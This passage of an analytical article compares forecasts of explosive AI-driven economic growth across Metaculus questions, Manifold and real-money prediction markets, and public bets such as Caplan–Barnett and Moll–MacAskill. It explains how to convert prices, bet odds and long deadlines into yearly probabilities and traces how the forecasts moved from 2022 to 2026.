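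The same reasoning helps explain the forecast for growth five years after AGI. In June 2026, its median was only 6 percent, while forecasters on the gap question gave even odds that 25 percent growth would arrive within about five years of AGI. Sceptics of explosive growth can express their view on the first question by forecasting an ordinary growth rate. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI* (2024) shows an upper quartile of 23.3 percent in June 2025, so a large minority expected something close to an explosion.

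### The transformative AI date

Metaculus forecasts put transformative AI earlier than explosive growth. Whether the earlier date can be used as a growth forecast depends on how transformative AI is defined. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the original definition, which has no growth rate and requires AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra's definition and the one in the 2022 tournament's survey both use growth thresholds, but hers requires only AI capable of reaching the threshold, while the survey's requires the growth itself.

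The title of Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) doesn't settle which meaning of the term applies, but its forecasters clearly did not treat it as another name for 30 percent growth. In July 2025, their median date was June 2037, while the median on the date question for 30 percent growth was October 2050. Forecasters on the first question gave an 89 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive this century. That autumn, forecasters on the date question gave about a two-thirds chance of a year of 30 percent growth over the same period. A person who held both views would give at least a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives this century without any year of 30 percent growth.

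## How to turn market prices and public bets into probabilities

Traders in a prediction market can profit by correcting a price they think is wrong, while Metaculus users gain little by correcting a forecast. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens. A trader who thinks the event has a 30 percent chance buys the contract if it costs less than 30 cents and bets against the event if it costs more. Either trade moves the price towards her estimate.

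Reading the price as a probability works well when many people trade on a question that resolves next month, but markets on explosive growth have few traders and distant deadlines. Manifold's 45 percent chance of a year of 30 percent world growth before 2043 could stay there for years because a trader who thought the chance was 15 percent would have no financial reason to correct it. No real-money market appears to cover growth of 15 or 30 percent, though some public bets do.

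### Barnett's markets on Manifold

The table shows mid-2025 prices in Matthew Barnett's series of Manifold markets on whether the world economy will grow 30 percent in a single year. Mana is Manifold's play money.

| Deadline | Price | Date | Traders | Mana in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 3% | July 2025 | 19 | 1,312 |
| Before 2035 | 25% | May 2025 | 44 | 4,140 |
| Before 2043 | 45% | July 2025 | 30 | 1,303 |

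In February 2026, the price for 2035 on Manifold was 24 percent. A comment under the 2043 market quotes the full rules of a separate market for growth before 2040 and gives that market's price as 36 percent, so a reader can easily mistake the 2040 deadline for part of the 2043 rules.

These prices are consistent with one another and imply that the chance of a first explosive year is about 3 percent a year until 2035 and almost 4 percent a year after that. But the sums bet are very small. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes how bets of around 300 mana, worth about $3, caused a price to spike. At that rate, all the mana in the 2043 market was worth about $13. One trader on Manifold thought 30 percent growth might come "around 2033 if everything goes right" and had backed this opinion with 30 mana, or 30 cents.

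Small bets can still be informative. In the episode with the extinction statement, other traders pushed the price back down after each purchase, and the buyer turned out to be right. But when a few dollars can move a price, the price may reflect the opinion of whoever traded last.

### Money tied up for years

A distant deadline makes it expensive to correct a wrong price. Imagine a real-money contract with the same deadline as the 2043 market. It pays $1 after about seventeen and a half years, and a safe investment earns 4 percent a year in the meantime. A dollar paid that far in the future is worth about 50 cents today. A trader who gives the event a 15 percent chance would therefore pay at most

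0.15 × 50 cents = 7.5 cents

for a contract that pays if it happens. For the opposite contract, which pays if it doesn't happen, she would pay at most

0.85 × 50 cents = 43 cents

The two contracts together cost $1, so the opposite contract costs less than 43 cents only when the contract on the event costs more than 57 cents. At any price between about 8 and 57 cents, she does better leaving her money in the safe investment. A price of 45 cents is well within that range.

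Traders can't earn bank interest on mana, but a good forecaster may earn far more than 4 percent a year by using it in markets that resolve next week. Traders can also sell before the deadline, so someone who expects opinion to change soon may find it worthwhile to trade on a question about 2043. She is then betting on what other traders will think, as well as on growth. An exchange can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on money in open positions.

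For the same reason, prices that contradict each other can persist. In February 2026, Manifold traders gave a 63 percent chance that world output would rise or fall by at least 10 percent in one of the next 15 years, and a 62 percent chance of this happening in one of the next 20. If both periods start in the same year, the probability for the longer one must be at least as high. A trader could spend 62 mana betting on the event within 20 years and 37 betting against it within 15. At least one bet would pay 100 mana, and both would if the event came in the last five years. But the guaranteed profit is only 1 mana on 99, and it might take 15 years or more to collect.

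### Long shots priced too high

Gamblers tend to pay too much for unlikely outcomes, a pattern best known from horse racing. Traders have little incentive to correct such a price, even over a short period. In the 2027 market on Manifold, a trader who was certain that world output would not jump by 30 percent had to risk 97 mana to win 3, and then wait more than a year for the statistics.

Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000%* is an extreme example. Growth of 10,000 percent would make the world economy 101 times as large in a single year. In April 2025, the market's 14 traders priced this at 3 percent before 2027, 14 percent before 2035 and 35 percent before 2100.

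The price of hundredfold growth by the 2027 deadline was 3 percent, and three months later the price of 30 percent growth by the same deadline was also 3 percent. Taken literally, the two prices mean that if output grew by 30 percent in 2025 or 2026, it would almost certainly grow a hundredfold, which nobody is likely to believe. A better explanation is that 3 percent is about as low as a neglected price on this kind of question goes, so a reader can learn almost nothing from it about whether the real probability is 1 percent or one in a million.

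For 2035, the price of hundredfold growth was more than half the price of 30 percent growth, which is also hard to believe. But someone certain that hundredfold growth was impossible would have earned only about 1.6 percent a year by betting against it for the 2035 deadline, and 0.6 percent a year for the 2100 deadline. If the prices of hundredfold growth are mostly noise, part of the 25 percent for ordinary explosive growth may be noise too, though there is no reliable way to calculate how much.

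### Real-money contracts stop at 6.1 percent

Traders can bet dollars on US growth in individual years as far ahead as 2036. Robinhood, a brokerage, offers these contracts through several exchanges, including Kalshi. Each contract covers a range of growth half a percentage point wide, except the lowest and highest, which are open-ended. The highest range in Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2030* is "6.1% or above", so that contract pays the same dollar whether growth is 6.1 percent or 61 percent.

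The price of the top range can therefore only set a rough upper limit on the probability of explosive growth. In August 2026, that range cost 10 cents in Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2032* and 9 cents in its *US real GDP growth in 2033*. In December, the top range in Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2036* cost no more than 6 cents, since it was not among the five most expensive ranges and the fifth cost 6 cents. If these prices were good estimates, the chance of 15 percent growth would be at most 10 percent in 2032, 9 percent in 2033 and 6 percent in 2036.

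Manifold traders have been far more willing to bet on fast growth. In February 2026, they gave an 18 percent chance that US output would grow by more than 10 percent in 2029. In December 2026, the three most expensive growth ranges for 2030 on Robinhood cost 13, 8 and 8 cents. The top range, which started at 6.1 percent, was not among them, so real-money traders gave growth that fast at most an 8 percent chance. The ten months between the two prices hardly explain such a wide gap.

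The Robinhood market has 14 ranges, so someone with no opinion who spread a dollar evenly across them would pay about 7 cents for each. The top range's price of 9 or 10 cents is only slightly higher, and may mostly reflect how little thought traders had given it.

Other prices look accidental. In Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2034*, growth of 0.6 to 1.0 percent and of 2.1 to 2.5 percent both cost 13 cents in December 2026, while growth of 1.6 to 2.0 percent, which lies between them, cost no more than 10. Few forecasters would have a reason to think the middle range less likely than both of the others. Even in Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2027*, the ranges of 2.1 to 2.5 and 2.6 to 3.0 percent cost 18 and 20 cents, but the next most expensive was 1.1 to 1.5 percent, at 13 cents, rather than 1.6 to 2.0 percent.

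Polymarket's contracts are even less informative about extreme growth. The highest range shown in Accrue's *Will US GDP growth in 2026 be less than 0.5%?* is anything above 2.5 percent. None of the top traders listed there had paid more than $50 for a position.

Contracts on official growth figures leave little room for dispute. Robinhood's contracts settle on the first estimate for the year from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that calculates US GDP, and ignore later revisions. They have no prior-peak rule. When the facts are less clear, a Kalshi employee decides whether an event meets the rules, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains, while Polymarket uses a much more complicated process.

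### What winnings are worth after an explosion

Even in a busy market with a near deadline, the price of a contract on explosive growth could differ from the probability that it pays. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who study what financial markets imply about advanced AI, explain that market prices weight the probability of each outcome by how much an extra dollar is worth in that outcome. An extra dollar is worth less to someone who has become rich, and this contract pays when the average person is richer than expected, so traders should be willing to pay less for it than its probability suggests.

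For a single trader, the highest price worth paying follows from

price / (1 − price) = [belief / (1 − belief)] × w

where w is the worth of a dollar if the event happens, divided by its worth if it doesn't. Suppose she gives explosive growth a 20 percent chance and expects a dollar to be worth a third as much to her afterwards. Her belief is equivalent to odds of 0.25. Multiplying by one third gives 0.083, which corresponds to a price of only 7.7 cents.

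The correction can also go the other way. Explosive growth might make shareholders rich and leave many workers without a wage. A worker who expected a dollar to be worth twice as much to her after losing her job could sensibly pay 33 cents for the same contract, as insurance. Both the size and the direction of the correction therefore depend on who trades.

The drop in a dollar's value to traders after a boom could be large enough to matter for the 2033 contract. If fast growth nearly always lasted for several years, growth of 15 percent in any year up to 2033 would usually mean growth above 6.1 percent in 2033. The price of 9 cents would then suggest only about a 10 percent chance that a lasting boom begins by that year. For a price of 9 cents to reflect a belief of 20 percent, a dollar would have to be worth about 40 percent as much to traders after the boom. That is plausible for someone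 with large investments who expects the boom to continue, but not for someone whose income has risen by 15 percent.

A trader who cares only about money ignores outcomes in which humans go extinct, because nobody can collect winnings or regret losses afterwards. Suppose she gives a 20 percent chance to a boom, 20 percent to extinction without a boom and 60 percent to ordinary growth. She should pay up to 20/80, or 25 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if a boom happens. If half of the booms ended in extinction before the contract paid, the figure would fall to 10/70, or 14 cents. The price is therefore closer to the probability of a boom given that humans survive until the payout than to its overall probability.

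Interest rates offer indirect evidence of what investors expect, from markets with much more money at stake than prediction markets. People who expect to become rich or to die soon have less reason to save, so Chow and colleagues argue that either expectation should raise real interest rates. They argue that low long-term rates therefore meant investors either thought transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or badly underestimated it. But rates also depend on other factors, such as government borrowing, and a high rate would not show whether investors expected a boom or a catastrophe. High share prices for AI companies are just as ambiguous, since a company can make enormous profits in an economy that grows by 3 percent.

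### Three public bets

A bettor who risks L dollars to win W breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

p × W = (1 − p) × L, so p = L / (L + W)

In his 2023 bet with Bryan Caplan on 30 percent world growth, Barnett risks $500 to win $2,000, so he breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 500/2,500, or 20 percent.

Barnett argues that AI workers can multiply much faster than human ones. Caplan, in *Explosive Growth Bet*, replies that hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones, will hold back growth. He asks how output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to assemble building permits. His question overstates the growth Barnett needs, since 30 percent would win him the bet, but the same permits would delay much of the construction needed to reach even that.

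Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, made a different bet with Caplan. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether the change will be for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he loses $1,000. He breaks even if his probability of winning is 1,000/6,000, or about 17 percent.

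The Moll and MacAskill bet of August 2026 has the largest stakes and the nearest deadline. It is three bets at the same odds on whether US output per head will grow by 15 percent by the end of 2033. William MacAskill risks $10,000 against Benjamin Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each risk $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. In total, the side betting on fast growth risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the probability of that growth is 20 percent.

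| | Caplan and Barnett | Caplan and Karnofsky | Moll and Ho against MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning condition for the side expecting change | World output 30% above its earlier peak | World output at least 4 times or at most half its 2024 level | US output per head 15% above its earlier peak |
| Deadline | January 1, 2043 | End of 2044 | End of 2033 |
| Break-even probability | 20% | 17% | 20% |
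| Value of the stakes | Follows the S&P 500 share index from July 27, 2023 | Rises with consumer prices | Rises with consumer prices from August 2026 |
| Rebounds | Prior-peak rule | Fixed 2024 baseline | Prior-peak rule |
| Output missing from official figures | No provision | Counts, if Caplan finds it plausible | Doesn't count |
| Disputes | No judge named | Caplan decides | A neutral arbiter, not yet chosen |

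The three events differ enough that one bet could succeed while another fails. If the world economy grew by 30 percent in one year and 3.1 percent in each of the other 19, Barnett would win, but Karnofsky would lose because the economy would be only 2.3 times its 2024 size in 2044. Karnofsky would need four such years to win. If growth were instead a steady 7.2 percent a year, output would quadruple and Karnofsky would win, although growth would never come close to Barnett's threshold.

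Karnofsky's break-even figure of 17 percent covers a collapse as well as a boom, so it should not be quoted as a forecast of explosive growth. If he thought the two equally likely, he could accept the bet while giving each a chance of just over 8 percent.

### How the terms deal with strange outcomes

Caplan and Barnett linked their stakes to the S&P 500 because, as Caplan writes, $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. The winnings therefore rise with share prices, which may shift the break-even probability. Suppose the index rises tenfold by 2043 with explosive growth and fourfold without it. Barnett would then win $20,000 or lose $2,000, so in dollars he would break even at 9 percent. But if each dollar became less valuable to him in proportion to the rise in share prices, the two effects would cancel out and his break-even probability would return to 20 percent.

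Linking a bet's payout to consumer prices protects the winner from inflation, but not from money being worth less to them once they are richer. For the Moll and MacAskill bet, the break-even probability would rise from 20 to 43 percent if a dollar after the boom was worth a third as much to a bettor. It would rise to only 22 percent if a dollar was worth 13 percent less, in line with a 15 percent rise in income.

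For Karnofsky, the effect depends on whether he wins through a boom or a collapse. Suppose his income follows world output, and a dollar is worth half as much to him when his income doubles. If he could win only through a boom, he would need to give it about a 30 percent chance to break even. If he could win only through a collapse, a 5 percent chance would be enough, because he would collect the $5,000 when he badly needed it. This assumes Caplan could still pay.

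MacAskill pays Moll in cash if he loses, but if he wins, Moll gives the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or other existential risks. His break-even probability therefore also depends on how much good he thinks such a donation could do once growth had exploded.

In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan promises to judge world output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", counting production that official statistics might miss. Karnofsky's example is AI systems that build huge amounts in outer space for their own purposes, without selling anything to people. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely plausible that output crossed either threshold, which partly offsets Karnofsky's disadvantage in having his opponent as the judge. If either of them dies or becomes incapacitated, three named substitutes can decide the official winner, but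 the money is no longer due.

Barnett dealt with the problem differently in an earlier bet with Ted Sanders. He risks $1,000 to win $4,000, with the same deadline and growth threshold as in the Caplan bet, but he also wins if world primary energy use exceeds its earlier peak by 30 percent in a single year. Energy is a physical quantity, so a boom could show up there even if price adjustments hid it in GDP. Sanders gave him this second way to win at the same odds, which suggests that Sanders thought the chance of at least one of these events was below 20 percent.

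The Moll and MacAskill bet depends entirely on the BEA's figures, which makes it easier to settle but more likely to miss something strange. Moll added the prior-peak rule a day after proposing the bet, so that he and Ho would not lose because of a rebound from a recession. MacAskill added the clause that only humans count as population. Without it, an official decision to count AI systems as people could have lowered output per head and made his side lose.

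### What a bet reveals about the bettors

If Caplan and Barnett care only about the money and value it equally in every outcome, their bet shows that Barnett's probability is above 20 percent and Caplan's is below it. Their probabilities could be 21 and 19 percent, or 90 and 1 percent, so it would be wrong to report 20 percent as either one's forecast or as a compromise between them.

We can use outside forecasts to estimate which side of the bet is better. Metaculus forecasters gave Barnett a 15 percent chance of winning, which would make his expected loss $125 in 2023 dollars. Manifold's 45 percent would give him an expected gain of $625.

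These bets don't tie up funds for years because nobody hands over money until they are settled, but the winner has to trust the loser to pay. The Moll and MacAskill bet has no escrow and relies on the bettors' reputations. If the side expecting fast growth thought it would receive only 80 percent of its winnings on average but would pay its own losses in full, its break-even probability would rise from 20 to 24 percent.

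The size of a bet also affects how well we can infer the bettor's beliefs from it. Someone might risk a few hundred dollars over twenty years just to draw attention to an argument. Ho's $200,000 is harder to dismiss that way, though someone with large investments in AI companies might take his side as a hedge. Such an investor would lose the bet only in a world where those investments had probably done very well, so they could take it even if they thought fast growth somewhat more likely than 20 percent. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* takes both sides to be sincere and calls their disagreement "genuine and important", but sides with Moll.

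## How to compare the forecasts, and how they have moved since 2022

The forecasts cover different periods, so they are easier to compare when each is converted into a chance per year. The superforecasters' 2.75 percent in the XPT covers 78 years, while the 20 percent at which MacAskill's side breaks even in its bet with Moll and Ho covers little more than seven. The conversion also helps show whether a forecast has really changed, because the probability of a boom before a fixed deadline should fall as uneventful years pass, even if nobody changes their mind.

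### A chance per year

Suppose the chance that explosive growth begins is the same every year until it happens. The probability that it hasn't happened after T years is then e^(−hT), where h is the hazard rate. If a forecaster gives it a probability P over those years, the hazard rate is

h = −ln(1 − P) / T

Manifold's 2043 market stood at 45 percent with 17.5 years to go. If the yearly chance is constant, that works out to 3.4 percent a year (−ln(0.55) / 17.5 = 0.598 / 17.5). Dividing 45 by 17.5 would give only 2.6 percent, which is too low because each year's chance applies only if the boom hasn't already come.

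The table applies the formula to the tournament medians published by Hadshar, to two Metaculus forecasts, and to the odds in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Years | Hazard rate | Chance over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 15% world growth | 2.75% | 78 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| XPT AI experts (five people) | 15% world growth | 25% | 78 | 0.4% | 4% |
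| Metaculus on Caplan's bet | 30% world growth | 15% | 17 | 0.9% | 9% |
| Metaculus date question, October 2025 | 30% world growth | 50% | 29 | 2.4% | 21% |
| Break-even odds of the August 2026 bet | 15% US growth per head | 20% | 7.4 | 3.0% | 26% |
| Manifold's 2043 market | 30% world growth | 45% | 17.5 | 3.4% | 29% |

The forecasts cover different lengths of time, so their yearly rates compare differently from their raw percentages. Manifold's price is 16 times the superforecasters' median, but its yearly rate is about 95 times theirs. The five AI experts' 25 percent is higher than the bet's 20 percent, but its yearly rate is about an eighth of the bet's.

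The assumption of a constant rate is the weak point. Hardly anyone who expects AI to cause the boom thinks it is as likely to begin next year as in 2045. The combined forecast on Metaculus for when world output will first exceed its earlier peak by 30 percent also implies a rate that changes over time. In October 2025, the implied rate was about 2.8 percent a year through 2035, 2.1 percent from then until 2055, and 1.0 percent from then until 2123.

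A distant deadline can therefore make a forecaster look more sceptical than she is. Someone who gives explosive growth a 45 percent chance by 2043, and thinks it will never come if it hasn't by then, also gives it a 45 percent chance by 2100. The formula converts the same beliefs to 3.4 percent a year for the 2043 deadline and 0.8 percent a year for the 2100 deadline.

But that problem can't explain the gap between Manifold and the superforecasters. Anyone who gives 30 percent growth a 45 percent chance by 2043 must give 15 percent growth at least a 45 percent chance by 2100, no matter how the risk varies from year to year. The superforecasters gave 15 percent growth by 2100 a 2.75 percent chance.

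Differences in the events are harder to correct for. The bet is about growth of 15 percent per head in the United States, which is much easier to reach than the 30 percent for the world in Manifold's question. Someone who accepted the bet's break-even rate of 3.0 percent a year would have to give a lower rate for Manifold's event, but Manifold's rate is 3.4 percent, so the two forecasts are further apart than they look.

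The odds of a bet aren't a consensus forecast either. Barnett's 2023 bet with Caplan also breaks even at 20 percent, but over nineteen and a half years, which is 1.1 percent a year. Different people made the two bets, on different events at the same odds, so a chart of the annual figures would misleadingly suggest that expectations almost tripled in three years.

### The Metaculus record since 2024

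Few forecasts of explosive growth date from 2022 and 2023, apart from the tournament, its follow-up survey and Barnett's bet. Dated copies of the Metaculus question pages show how each forecast has moved since late 2024. Each row below covers a separate question, so forecasts can be compared over time only within a row.

| Metaculus question | Oct 2024–Feb 2025 | Mid-2025 | Autumn 2025 | Feb 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 or later |
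|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year of 30% world growth | Mar 2051 | Oct 2050 | Jan 2055 | Oct 2059 | — | — |
| Output doubles over four years before 2050 | 34% | — | 43% | — | 40% | — |
| Caplan loses his bet on 30% growth by 2043 | 15% | — | 15% | — | — | — |
| 30% year within 15 years of human-level AI | 57% | — | 58% | — | — | — |
| Years from AGI to 25% growth | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
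| World growth five years after AGI | 9.3% | 9.5% | — | — | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Highest yearly growth this century | 11.5% | — | 11.2% | — | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Transformative AI | — | June 2037 | May 2042 | May 2040 | June 2039 | — |

The forecast date for the first year of 30 percent growth has moved most clearly. Metaculus users' median was March 2051 in October 2024 and slightly earlier in July 2025. By February 2026 it was October 2059, about eight and a half years later than in October 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of Metaculus.

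If the yearly chance of a boom stays constant, the median date moves back by a year for every year without one. This accounts for 16 months of the delay. The other seven years reflect a lower yearly chance, about 2.1 percent instead of 2.6.

Small changes in probability also move the median date a lot when the event is unlikely in any one year. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the median moved almost five years later, but the probability of 30 percent growth by 2043 on the same curve fell only from about 35 to 31 percent.

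The forecast on Kiely's question, whether output will double over four years before 2050, seems to have moved the other way, from 34 percent in late 2024 to 43 percent in October 2025. Both changes could have occurred because forecasters increasingly expect a more gradual boom, since output can double in four years without growing 30 percent in any single year.

The two forecasts started far apart and converged. In October 2024, the date question implied about a 48 percent chance of 30 percent growth before 2050, against 34 percent for the doubling in Kiely's question. A year later the figures were 44 and 43 percent, and by the first half of 2026 both were about 40 percent. The rise on Kiely's question may therefore have corrected an oddly low forecast and had little to do with news about AI or the economy.

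Other forecasts have hardly moved. In December 2024, Metaculus users gave a 57 percent chance that a four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling. The figure was the same in October 2025, and the number of forecasters had risen only from 221 to 222. A similar question about slower doublings, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), stood at 61 percent in both September and October 2025. The median date for ten-year average growth above 6 percent moved by one month between June 2025 and June 2026, from December 2052 to January 2053. These numbers may be steady only because few users have come back to update their forecasts.

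Expectations for near-term growth have risen a little. In November 2025, users answering Barnett's question expected the world economy to grow by 3.79 percent in 2030, and by June 2026 they expected 4.39 percent. The upper quartile in June was only 6.01 percent, so most of them expected a very good year by past standards but far short of explosive growth.

### A change of mind or a change of participants

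Metaculus publishes the number of forecasters and its weighting formula, so readers can estimate how much of a change in a forecast could be due to new forecasters joining.

Take the date of transformative AI. In July 2025, 155 Metaculus users had a median of June 2037. By October, there were 163 forecasters and the median was May 2042. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the newcomers' largest possible weight. If all eight forecast last, the formula gives them 29 percent of the total.
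2. Find the change in probability. The chance of transformative AI by June 2037 was 50 percent in July and, reading between the quartiles of the October curve, about 40 percent in October.
3. Find what the newcomers would have had to believe. If x is their average probability and nobody else changed, then 0.71 × 50 + 0.29 × x = 40, so x is about 16 percent.

It would not be unusual to find eight people who gave transformative AI a 16 percent chance by mid-2037, so the five-year delay is no evidence that any of the original 155 had become more sceptical.

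The same method gives a different result for growth five years after AGI, where new forecasters alone cannot explain the fall. In June 2025, the Metaculus question had 32 forecasters and an upper quartile of 23.3 percent. About a year later it had 35 forecasters and an upper quartile of 11.6 percent, which means a one-in-four chance of growth above that rate. The 2025 forecast put that chance at roughly 45 percent. The three newcomers could hold at most 27 percent of the weight, so even if they all thought such growth impossible, the chance would have fallen only to about a third. Some of the earlier forecasters must therefore have lowered their forecasts, withdrawn, or gained weight by entering a low forecast again.

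On Metaculus, the upper quartile for the highest growth this century also fell, from 76.1 percent in February 2025 to 28.9 percent in August 2026. The six newcomers could have up to 39 percent of the weight on that question, enough to explain the whole drop.

The forecast on Kiely's question rose from 34 to 43 percent while only one person joined. A newcomer gets at most 6 percent of the weight on that question, which can move the weighted median past only about 3 percent of the older forecasts. Earlier forecasters must therefore have updated, unless almost none of them had answered between 34 and 43 percent. The date question had 114 forecasters in both October 2025 and February 2026, so its move to 2059 probably also came from existing forecasters changing their answers.

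None of this distinguishes a new opinion from an old one that a forecaster has entered again. A sceptic who returns after three years and enters the same probability counts for more afterwards. Only the individual forecasts would show the difference, and Metaculus's summary figures don't include them.

### Manifold prices in both directions

Two lists of Manifold prices, the first from Manifold in 2025 and the second from February 2026, include several of the same markets.

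| Market | 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World growth above 21% in some year this century | 28% | 58% |
| World output rises or falls by 10% in one of the next 15 years | 47% | 63% |
| World output doubles in five years | 9% | 9% |
| GDP growth averages more than 7% around 2030 | 44% | 35% |

Whether the crowd's belief in explosive growth seems to have risen or fallen depends on the market chosen, since the forecast doubled in the first market and fell by a fifth in the last.

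The largest rise probably began because the old price was wrong. Traders put the chance of 21 percent growth by 2100 at 28 percent, while traders in another market put the chance of 30 percent growth before 2043 at 45 percent. The second event requires faster growth by an earlier date, so its price should have been lower. The first market's rise to 58 percent removed the contradiction, and a single trader who noticed it could have made much of that change.

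The price for 30 percent growth before 2035 is a better guide to opinion, because its deadline is close enough that the passage of time should noticeably lower the price. It was 25 percent on Manifold in May 2025 and 24 percent in February 2026. If traders had kept the same estimate of the chance of such growth per year, nine months without it would have lowered the price to 23 percent. Their views were therefore about the same, and if anything slightly more bullish.

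By the same test, an unchanged forecast can hide a small change. In December 2024, Metaculus users gave 30 percent growth by 2043 a 15 percent chance. If the chance were the same each year, a year without such growth should have lowered the forecast to just over 14 percent. The forecast was still 15 percent the following autumn, but a difference of less than one point is too small to mean anything.

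### What superforecasters have answered since the tournament

During the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of 15 percent growth fell from 5 to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' stayed at 25 percent, according to *Asterisk* magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). Hadshar gives the superforecasters' final figure as 2.75 percent. The fall may not mean that forecasters were persuaded, because few people answered both early and late.

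Superforecasters answered the same question again in the follow-up survey, with a median of 3 percent. They do not appear to have answered it in any later published survey. Their best-known forecast of explosive growth predates GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so we can't infer their current views from it.

Their forecasts of AI's effect on society have also risen. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how large that effect would be by 2040. The members divided their probability among the levels of statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

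| Average expected level | Wave 1, 2025 | Wave 8, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

For experts and superforecasters, the institute compared only the 264 people who had answered both times, so a change of participants can't explain the shift. The superforecasters changed their forecasts the most. In 2025 they most often rated a technology of the decade as the most likely outcome, and in 2026 a technology of the century.

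Individual forecasts moved more than the averages show. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one level, and the other 74 percent stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

An effect like that of electricity doesn't require unusual growth, so the two highest levels are more relevant. Their combined probability changed little. Among all experts, including those who answered only one of the two waves, it was 32 percent in the first wave and 35 percent in the eighth. The superforecasters put it at about 32 percent in 2026.

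The panel's AGI forecasts suggest that superforecasters may also expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022. That year, they gave a 20.5 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In 2026, their median probability that most LEAP members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists was 80 percent, and their median date for that agreement, if it happens, was 2047. Someone who gave both 2026 answers would put the chance of agreement by 2047 at 40 percent.

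LEAP's definition is demanding. AGI must outperform all but the top tenth of professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The comparison is still loose, because the judges and many of the forecasters are different.

### AI timelines and growth forecasts

Metaculus forecasts for the first general AI system have moved earlier since 2022. According to Hadshar, users' median date was 2040 on October 31, 2022. Longterm Wiki's copy of the forecast gave April 2033 in February 2026, and Metaculus showed February 2033 that June. In the second half of the year, the Metaculus median was November 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. The date for a weaker kind of general AI barely changed over the four years, from 2028 to September 2027.

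Much of the shortening in AGI timelines came before the tournament ended. One XPT team noted that Metaculus's forecast date for AGI had moved 15 years earlier within months.

The date for 30 percent growth moved later between 2024 and 2026, which makes it tempting to conclude that forecasters have stopped expecting AI to cause an explosion. The dates for transformative AI allow a closer comparison, because copies of both forecasts exist for the same months:

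| | Transformative AI | First year of 30% growth | Difference between medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | June 2037 | October 2050 | 13 years |
| October 2025 | May 2042 | January 2055 | 13 years |
| February 2026 | May 2040 | October 2059 | 19 years |

In the second half of 2025, the forecast dates for transformative AI and explosive growth both moved four to five years later, as they would if people still expected the same gap between the two. The forecasts diverged only in the next four months, when the date for transformative AI moved two years earlier and the date for explosive growth moved almost five years later.

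The conditional forecasts are the clearest evidence of whether forecasters now expect less growth from the same AI, and they show no such decline. The probability of a year of 30 percent growth within 15 years of human-level AI was 57 percent in October 2024 and 58 percent on Metaculus a year later. The expected gap between AGI and 25 percent growth has varied between about three and five years, with no trend. In early 2025, Metaculus users put a quarter of their probability on such growth coming almost two years or more before AGI, so they did not treat AGI as a strict requirement.

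Metaculus's forecast of growth five years after AGI is the only conditional forecast that has fallen. It was 9.3 percent in October 2024, dropped to 6.0 percent by June 2026 and has since recovered to 7.4 percent. The top of the range has fallen much more than the middle, so forecasters seem to have lost confidence mainly in an extreme boom. Only 35 people answered, so this is weak evidence at most.

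In the newest figures, by contrast, users became more optimistic about both AI and its economic effects. Between June and the second half of 2026, the forecast date for general AI moved more than two years closer. Over roughly the same weeks, the forecast gap between AGI and 25 percent growth fell from 5.05 to 3.35 years on Metaculus, and expected growth five years after AGI rose.

Other forecasters distinguish more firmly between very capable AI and explosive growth, as the XPT superforecasters already did in 2022. In June and July 2026, LEAP experts forecast growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI surpasses people at most work by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 5 percent, up from about 2 percent over the past two decades, and gave growth of at least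 10 percent a one-in-ten chance. For developing economies, the median forecast was close to 6 percent, barely above their growth in the 2000s.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, make the distinction explicitly. They write that AI capabilities are already exploding and will continue to do so, but consider economic growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline for advanced economies is 4 to 5 percent growth, because they expect AI to affect output with long and variable lags. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their view is compatible with a much higher probability of explosive growth this century than the superforecasters gave.

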